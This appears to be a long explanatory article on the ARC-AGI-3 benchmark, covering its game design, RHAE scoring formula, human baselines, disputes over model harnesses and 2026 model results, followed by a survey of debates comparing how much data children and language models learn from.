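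If Hu is right, a person's advantage over a language model on these puzzles may come partly from eyesight. Experiments by Dubey and colleagues also suggest this, since people took far longer to finish a simple video game when its visual cues were hidden.

Chollet's 2019 paper partly answers this by explicitly listing geometry among the priors that ARC assumes. A solver without those priors doesn't meet the conditions of the test, so giving them to a machine is legitimate. But this also means that a low score could mean either that a system learns slowly or that it lacks the assumed priors. Systems can also do well without an image-based design. Gemini 3 Pro read the grids as numbers and scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 when the best competition entry had 24%, perhaps because pretraining had already taught it how such grids work.

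## ARC-AGI-3: counting the actions needed to learn a game

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give every solver the same few examples of a rule, so their scores can't measure whether a solver needed fewer. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the examples with small video games. Players decide what to try, and their score depends on how many moves they take.

### Learning a game without instructions

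ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the grid changes only when the player makes a move. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Players know which of these controls are available, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal.

Suppose a level shows a blue square, a yellow cell, and a red cell behind a wall. The player presses four keys in turn and sees the square move up, down, left and right, ending where it began. The player then takes six moves to reach the yellow cell, which makes the wall disappear, and ten more to reach the red cell, which ends the level. The total is 20 moves, but someone who already knew the rules would have needed only 16, so the player used four moves to learn how the game works.

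Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

Like the earlier puzzles, the games assume only Core Knowledge. The designers ruled out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. This excludes pictures of keys, which people had used to work out where to go in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues. The designers also avoided similarities to existing video games.

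The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes two further checks. A level fails the first if random play solves it more than once in 10,000 tries. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play solves the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 tries. Under the second check, two games are probably too similar if a single program solves both and is no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined. This is a practical measure related to the complexity terms in Chollet's formula, but it compares the games only with each other, not with a model's training data.

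ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the hidden ones, so practising on them should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

### What the score counts

ARC Prize chose to measure action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs to complete an unfamiliar game the first time they play it. It could instead have measured efficiency in data, time, computing or risk. An action is anything the player does that affects the game, such as pressing a key. Thinking isn't counted, and neither are calculations or retries that don't affect the game.

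The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, it compares the agent's number of actions, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the level score is

$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The squaring penalizes waste, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. An agent that takes fewer actions than the baseline can score above 1, but the cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the average. (An equation in the technical report squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the report's text also gives the maximum as 115%.)

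Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. If an agent completes $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, its score for the game is

$$G = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, s_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term is the weighted share of levels completed. It caps the game score, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The final result is the average of the scores for all games.

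For example, a game might have five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. Suppose an agent completes the first four levels and fails the fifth.

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | fails | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 2.5 |

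The agent scores 2.5/15, or 16.7%. If only completion counted, it would score 10/15, or 66.7%.

The squaring can decide which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose a slow agent completes all five levels with 20 actions each, while a quick one matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The slow agent scores 25% and the quick one 40%. Without the squaring, the slow agent would rank higher, with 50% to the quick one's 40%.

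Because a level can score above 1, an agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels can take 11 actions on the fifth and still score 100%. A perfect score therefore doesn't require matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has described it as requiring that.

To limit its costs, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A level completed that slowly would earn only about 4% of its weight, so ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible. But an agent has to finish each level to reach the next. In a five-level game, an agent stopped on level 2 also can't score on levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight.

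### The human baseline

According to the technical report, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game completed. Each person could try a game only once, for up to 30 minutes, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it completed every level.

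ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this describes what participants solved as a group, and a typical participant could not solve every game. Across the 25 public games, the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* total 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35.

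In another public game, ft09, four of ten people completed all six levels, and the other six people completed between zero and three. Even if all ten had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been 46%. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. These figures don't support that claim, and the hidden games are harder.

The baseline was originally the second-best player. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the upper-median player on each level. To find this player, it ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and takes the middle one, or whichever of the middle two used more actions. With four or five finishers, that is the third-place player. ARC Prize also raised the cap on the level score from 1.0 to 1.15.

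It gave a reason for each change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions, so a baseline set by a very efficient player partly reflected luck. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its method to get a striking result. One complaint is that only people who succeed affect the baseline. On the last level of the game sp80, which two of 12 people completed, the baseline would be the slower of those two, and the ten who failed would have no effect on it.

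This criticism is fair, since the baseline represents a typical successful player instead of a typical person. But the choice of baseline can't explain most of the gap at launch. Because of the limit on actions, a completed level earns at least about 4% of its weight, so a model that scored 0.5% can't have completed much more than an eighth of the levels by weight. A more generous baseline would not have helped the models finish more levels.

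### The revised launch scores

The launch scores in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* used the original baseline. The technical report gives revised ones:

| Model | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, though the change of baseline may not be the only cause. A more lenient baseline and a higher cap should not have lowered any model's score, yet GPT-5.4's fell. ARC Prize probably did something else too, perhaps running the models again.

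The differences between the models' scores are tiny. Matching the baseline on the first level of one six-level game adds less than 0.09 percentage points to an average over 55 games. The rise that put Opus 4.6 in first place equals the gain from about three such levels, which is too little to show which model was the better learner.

### From below 1% to 100%

Scores stayed low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose from 7.8% to nearly 100% in two months.

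The table gives results for two kinds of harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between requests and the form of its input. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The other kind, a provider's adapter, uses features the company designed for its own models. The latest standard results come from Faisal, and the other figures come from ARC Prize.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
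|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but its figures for the other recent models match the scores those models got with an adapter.

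*Results* also shows that a model can do well on the grid puzzles and badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Being able to work out a rule from examples that someone else has chosen is evidently not enough to learn how a game works.

Systems that run offline have also improved. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, the winning system scored 12.58%. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of those as it could. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. The runner-up finished 1.4 percentage points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

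### How GPT-6 Astra plays

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, with the adapter and the maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

RHAE can show that a system has caught up with people, but it hardly reflects a lead of this size because the score is capped at 1.15. If the baseline is 100 actions, an agent reaches the cap by taking 93, and taking only 48 doesn't raise its score further.

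Astra kept compact notes on each game. In a game with parts that extend, retract and rotate, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each step is a part's colour. It also recorded which cell to click for each operation. These notes amount to a small model of the game's rules, which Astra could use to plan its moves. Tsividis and colleagues thought people learned Atari games quickly in much the same way.

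Before launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems might need many more actions than a person to solve a game. Systems that search by brute force still do. Leading language models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules, and otherwise to fail, so much of the difference between their scores comes from how many games they understand.

### The dispute over harnesses

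At launch, ARC Prize excluded specially built harnesses from its official scores because they can contain their designers' solutions. It had found that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game tr87 without such a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On bp35, the model scored 0% either way. The Duke researchers had developed their harness using three other games, and its benefits evidently didn't carry over to every new game. The tr87 result also suggests that the model could read the grids well enough, which was less clear for the earlier puzzles.

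In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official test understated its models' abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI turned on two settings in its own software, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarized old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3%, compared with 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI titled its post *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

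Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of it, are still not allowed. General settings that every customer can use are acceptable if testers report them and the cost. He conceded that this creates a "potential parity issue" between companies. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of result.

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice matters (costs are to the nearest $1,000):

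| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort in the standard harness. It also criticizes comparisons of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

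Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't give a reason. With no effort, Astra may have put its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it may have used private reasoning, which the harness discards.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. ARC Prize's human participants had no notepad, but they remembered their train of thought from one action to the next. Under the standard harness, a model can keep notes but loses its train of thought after each action. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill. The standard harness also makes it easier to compare companies, because results with adapters partly reflect each company's software.

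The harness can change which model scores higher. In the standard harness, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. With their companies' own features, Astra leads by 100% to 97.7%. Whether machines have reached the human baseline of 100% also depends on the harness, since no score in the standard harness is close to it.

In a third arrangement, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants couldn't run code.

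### Actions, money and energy

Astra's maximum-effort run with the adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize estimates that people cost $12.78 per attempt, based on a $115 fee for a session of about nine games, plus a $5 bonus for each success. Since people completed 42% of their attempts at the public games, each completed game would cost about $35, so Astra costs roughly nine times as much. The gap may be smaller for the hidden games if people complete fewer of them.

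ARC Prize assumes that a brain uses 20 watts. This comes to 30 watt-hours per session, or 3.3 per game, worth about 0.067 cents at a typical electricity price. ARC Prize gives no energy figure for Astra, but a rough estimate from its price is that Astra would match the brain's energy use only if electricity, at the same rate, made up about two millionths of its cost.

| Resource | GPT-6 Astra | Human participants | More efficient |
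|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per level | 51.7% below the baseline | The baseline | Astra |
| Money per game | About $315 | $12.78, plus $5 if completed | People |
| Energy per game | No published figure | About 3.3 watt-hours for the brain | People, almost certainly |

The fee mostly pays for people's time and willingness to take part. The cost of Astra depends on what OpenAI charges, as do the plasticity figures of Singh and colleagues. The energy comparison also leaves out the energy used to train the model and to raise the person.

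Which row matters depends on the use. Counting actions makes sense when each one is slow, expensive or dangerous, as when a robot might break something. For a task where mistakes do no harm, such as a computer game, an employer would care more about the cost.

### Reasoning and practice that the score leaves out

Before pressing a key, a model can work through a long series of possible moves in its reasoning, and none of them count as actions. Chollet's main formula also leaves out computation. People can plan ahead too, but they had reasons not to do so for long. ARC Prize paid them for finishing games and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes, and trying a move took only a key press, which was often quicker than thinking it through.

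Astra needed fewer actions than successful human players, but those players might also have used fewer if they had had a reason to save them. OpenAI notes that models, like the players, don't know how the test scores them, so Astra was not deliberately saving actions to raise its score. Still, the conditions encouraged the model to plan and people to experiment.

Practice before the test is harder to assess. In the invented level, a player who recognised the rules on sight would finish in 16 moves. Against a baseline of 20, this earns the maximum score of 1.15, even though the player learned nothing during the game. An RHAE score therefore doesn't show whether a player already knew the rules or worked them out very quickly.

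Something similar may have helped Claude Opus 5. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize instead credits the model's score to better reasoning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

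Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though results on Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark is limited evidence, but stating the rules before the first move clearly shows prior knowledge. ARC Prize says its official leaderboard is for systems not specially prepared for the test. It can enforce this for harnesses because it runs them itself, but not for training data, which it can't inspect.

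Like scores on the earlier ARC tests, RHAE therefore doesn't account for priors or generalization difficulty. The near-perfect scores are strong evidence that the best models can complete games like these with as little interaction as people need, but weaker evidence that the models would learn as efficiently as people if both started with the same knowledge.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the "invention gap"

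ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and each move has a predictable effect, so they leave out much of what makes learning difficult elsewhere.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

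This could be a big change, because the first three tests used tasks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and few people find it easy to come up with a new idea. A baseline would also be hard to set by counting actions, because people who invent different things have not completed the same task.

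## Lifetime data: how much people and language models learn from

Most of what a language model knows before its first move in an ARC-AGI-3 game comes from pretraining. Several researchers have compared the amount of pretraining data with the amount a person takes in while growing up.

### Two hundred million words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, 18 years contain about 105,000 hours, which gives roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and treating the two as equal makes little difference here.)

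| Model's training tokens | Divided by 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, the top of this range. The human figure is also uncertain. Frank (2026) says in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about 280 to 2,800 words an hour. Patel's rate is therefore towards the high end for a young child, and a lower rate would widen the gap.

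Other estimates are similar. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early childhood and 1 to 10 trillion for many current models, which is 10,000 to a million times as many. According to *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, or about 5,000 childhoods.

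These ratios compare amounts of data, not sample efficiency, because the person and the model don't end up with the same skills. Someone who has heard or read 200 million words usually can't write in dozens of languages or answer questions about most branches of medicine. Some of the model's extra data goes into learning these additional skills.

### Counting bytes instead of words

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that a small child has taken in more data than a language model. Business Today's *Humans get a lot smarter than that* reports his calculation. Two million optic nerve fibres each carry about ten bytes a second, or 20 megabytes a second together. A two-year-old has been awake for about 32 million seconds, and so has received about 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a thirtieth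 as much.

LeCun repeated the argument in 2024 for a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Applying Patel's 2,000 words an hour to the same child shows how much the unit matters:

| What is counted | Child by age four | Model's training text | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 32 million | 10 trillion | Model, about 300,000-fold |
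| Bytes, LeCun's 2024 figures | 1,150 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Child, about 58-fold |
| Bytes, LeCun's later figures | 115 terabytes | 60 to 90 terabytes | Roughly equal |

The first two rows describe the same child and the same model. In an hour, the child hears 2,000 words, or about 4,000 bytes as text, and receives 72 gigabytes through the eyes, which is 18 million times as much. Switching from words heard to bytes of visual input is therefore enough to reverse the ranking of the child and the model.

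The third row comes from an interview with LeCun reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. LeCun puts the optic nerve at 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure, and a model's text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. He rounds both the child's visual data and the model's text to about 100 terabytes. He still concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI, although by these estimates the child no longer receives more data than the model.

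*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redoes LeCun's calculation for a twelve-year-old. It takes a lower data rate per optic nerve fibre from measurements of guinea-pig retinas, allows for the overlap between the two eyes, and compares the result with a newer text collection of 40 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the child has received about 4 times as much data as the collection contains, measured in stored bytes, or 15 times as much after adjusting for how predictable text is. LeCun's original assumptions would give a factor of 170.

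None of these figures measures how much a child learns from the data. A child who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives 72 gigabytes by LeCun's 2024 count. Almost none of it is new, so the hour hardly counts as experience under ARC Prize's definition. LeCun, however, sees the repetition in video as an advantage because it reveals the structure of the world.

Patel replies to LeCun that people born blind or deaf lack much of this sensory data and are as intelligent as anyone else. In a comment on the LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point about deafblind people, and adds that a fair count would include the images that models train on. The example of blind people is good evidence that children don't need a petabyte of visual data to learn language from so few words. Other senses could still help, since a blind child handles objects, moves about and hears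 people talk.

Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This claim is weaker because Patel gives no count, and a deaf child in a signing family may be exposed to as much language as a hearing child.

Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, including sensory input. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens and a model 10 trillion, the model has had 100 times as much data. With 10 billion and 100 trillion, it has had 10,000 times as much. The model still gets more data than the person, but the gap is much smaller than when only words are counted.

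### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model, if a synapse (a connection between nerve cells) counts as one parameter. Patel and the LessWrong post both test this explanation with a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The version here comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

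$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which a larger model or more training data would not reduce. $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants.

Patel claims that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data to reach the same loss. The claim is easy to check if $a$ and $b$ are equal:

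1. Training cost is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. On a fixed budget, a developer who adds 1% to the parameters has to give up about 1% of the data.
2. The best split is the one where such a swap no longer helps. With equal exponents, this happens when the two fractions are equal.
3. An infinite $N$ reduces the first fraction to zero. The second can then double without changing the loss.
4. Doubling $B/D^b$ means dividing $D$ by $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ is 0.3, the data shrinks by a factor of $2^{3.33}$, or about 10.

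When the exponents differ, the saving is $(1 + b/a)^{1/b}$, which doesn't include $A$, $B$ or $E$. Setting both exponents to 0.25 gives a 16-fold saving, and setting both to 0.35 gives a 7-fold saving, so Patel's tenfold figure is about right and doesn't depend on fine details of the fit.

The data saving depends on the starting split between parameters and data. Companies often train a fairly small model on more data than the best split would suggest, because a small model is cheaper to run. Its first fraction is then larger than its second, so adding parameters helps more. If the first fraction were three times the second, an infinitely large model would need about 100 times less data, with exponents of 0.3. To need 50,000 times less, the first fraction would have to be about 25 times the second.

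A model the size of a brain would reduce the data requirement by less than an infinitely large one would. The LessWrong post estimates that the brain has 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured parameter count of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Starting from the best split, with exponents of 0.3, multiplying $N$ by 15 cuts the data requirement by a factor of about 4.4. Size may well be one reason people need less data, but by this equation it is a minor one.

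Patel concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". The equation describes one family of networks trained in one way, so it can't show what would put a learner on a better curve. But it makes it hard to argue that today's networks would reach one just by getting larger.

Developers can also get more out of the data they have. According to the LessWrong post, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. In Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, a model learns to write one document from a related one, and developers add its output to the training set. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Companies have had little reason to use such methods while new text was cheaper than extra computing.

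### Is the comparison unfair?

The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. Its main example is driving, which a teenager learns in about 30 hours, while self-driving systems have needed enormous amounts of data. But the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The post calls the 30 hours fine-tuning, the short specialised training that follows pretraining.

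Patel replies that adding those years doesn't close the gap. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. According to the LessWrong post, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads come to only about 70 times the teenager's hours, though it also trains on billions of simulated miles. The companies may not train on all the miles driven.

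Another explanation the post gives for this case is that the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed parameters, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. In the scaling law, a small fixed $N$ makes the first fraction large, and the developer can only compensate with a great deal of data.

Byrnes objects that a gap between people and programs would remain even if both learned from the same amount of data. Byrnes says that no existing general learning program could drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If one could, Byrnes argues, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger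 version of EfficientZero V2, one of the Atari agents, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The author also agrees that programs need a few missing ideas to learn the way people do.

Two years of driving is about 17,500 hours, hundreds of times as many as a teenager needs. So both sides expect a system built with today's methods to need much more practice than a person, which makes their views closer than the post's title implies. They disagree about how fundamental the cause is.

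According to the post, the missing piece may be a learned model of the world in which a system can practise. Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised inside its own simulation of the game and beat earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. But such methods need more computing for each hour of real experience. Byrnes doubts that they are relevant to the comparison with people, because a person's imagined practice takes up part of their lifetime too. Someone who replays a chess game in their head isn't taking in much else while they do it.

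### Evolution as earlier training

People also start with what evolution has given them. If billions of years of natural selection count as pretraining, a newborn has already had more training than any language model.

Patel objects that the results of all this selection have to pass through the genome, which is too small to hold a trained network. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome fits in about 750 megabytes. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for learning, including what the brain should treat as success, and that each person learns the equivalent of the parameters during their lifetime.

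At LeCun's two bytes per token, 750 megabytes is the size of 375 million tokens. Adding all of it to a person's 200 million words would narrow the gap from a factor of 50,000–1,000,000 to about 17,000–350,000. But a small amount of information can be extremely useful. The program for a good learning method may be short, and finding it may have taken a vast number of lives.

The LessWrong post emphasises how much computing this search takes. It treats each life as one trial in a process that selected hunger, pain, curiosity and other drives. Curiosity seems fairly easy to copy. Agent57, a DeepMind program that rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari test. Other drives might take a lot of computing to rediscover.

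In Chollet's terms, evolution supplied people with priors rather than experience, because no child experiences its ancestors' lives. An evaluator who counts those lives as a person's data should also count, for the machine, the data used in every earlier model and failed experiment that led to its design.

### The cost of one more skill

Patel has a second reply to the argument from evolution. If pretraining only brings a model level with a newborn, or even with an educated adult, the model should then learn further skills with about as little training as an adult needs. Instead, Patel says, each skill takes hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers, marking guides and explanations of their reasoning. Companies recruit people just to convert old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while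 a student would try a textbook problem once or twice.

The LessWrong post instead treats in-context learning as the machine equivalent of an adult learning something new. A trained model can pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 support this comparison, because the best models learn its new games in about as few moves as people.

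The right comparison depends on whether the learner has to retain the skill. A model can learn a skill quickly in context, but loses it in the next session unless it can read its notes. A person who learns a programming language this month still knows most of it next month. The LessWrong post acknowledges that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release and retain what is learned, is one of the capabilities models still lack.

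Patel's evidence has a weakness too. Job advertisements and the data industry's revenue, which Patel puts at billions of dollars a year, show how much data AI companies buy, which may be more than a model needs to match a competent beginner. A company might pay for hundreds of experts because the last few percentage points of reliability are worth a lot to its customers. Settling the matter would require teaching the same new skill to people and to pretrained models, and recording how many examples each needed to reach the same level and keep it.

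### Models that read only as much as a child

Limiting the model's data can make the comparison fairer. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. A second category allows 10 million.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results of the 2025 contest. Models could go through their data only about ten times, because children don't hear the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times. The rules don't limit how much computation models use. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the next contest, says that entries probably use no more computation than a child's brain does.

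The results depended heavily on the skill:

- **Grammar:** Given two similar sentences, a model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. Some models with 100 million words did about as well as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters.
- **Understanding:** On a set of tasks such as recognising paraphrases, all the models fell short of both Llama and people, even after extra training on each task.
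- **World knowledge:** Models had to judge which of two statements fits a situation. They scored below 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

A model therefore doesn't need trillions of words for this kind of grammar test. *Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on transcripts of speech around individual children aged 6 to 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their grasp of meaning and world knowledge improved less than in models trained on artificial text. A single ratio between human and machine data doesn't show this difference between skills.

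No 2025 entry in the 100-million-word category beat the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT. GPT-BERT's best version scored 63.0 on the language tasks, while the 2025 winner scored 58.4. The same version of GPT-BERT scored 57.3 with a tenth of the words and a network about a quarter of the size. Many teams trained their models on simple text first and harder text later, but changes to the network or the training objective worked better.

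The contest is also relevant to LeCun's argument about vision. Until 2025, the contest had a category for models that learn from text and images together. Gul and colleagues closed it because it attracted few entries and none beat the organisers' own models. This is only weak evidence that images don't help. The organisers supplied the images in a processed form that may have held the models back, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child experiences.

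BabyLM models have not acquired reliable in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the necessary circuits form only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 25 to 50 times the contest's upper limit. This matters for the dispute between Patel and the LessWrong post because a pretrained model may learn from a few examples as a person does, but it acquires that ability from far more text than a person ever encounters.

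The 2026 contest added a category in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their model was in first place when they submitted it, with 52.4 points against 45.9 for the organisers' model. They had a larger language model shorten the English text and translate it into the other two languages.

The rules allow such help and count only the words that the final model reads. But the helper had learned from much more text, and some of what it learned went into the shortened passages. Edman and Fraser's separate tests suggest that this contributed less to their success than joining short snippets into longer passages. On the published tasks, joining snippets raised the average score by 6.3 points, while shortening and translating added 2.7.

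### Children speed up

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, published a direct comparison of children and language models in August 2026. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), published the same month, reports that Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator". GPT-2 is a small OpenAI model from 2019. His remark is compatible with BabyLM's good grammar scores, because picking the better of two sentences is much easier than producing a sensible one.

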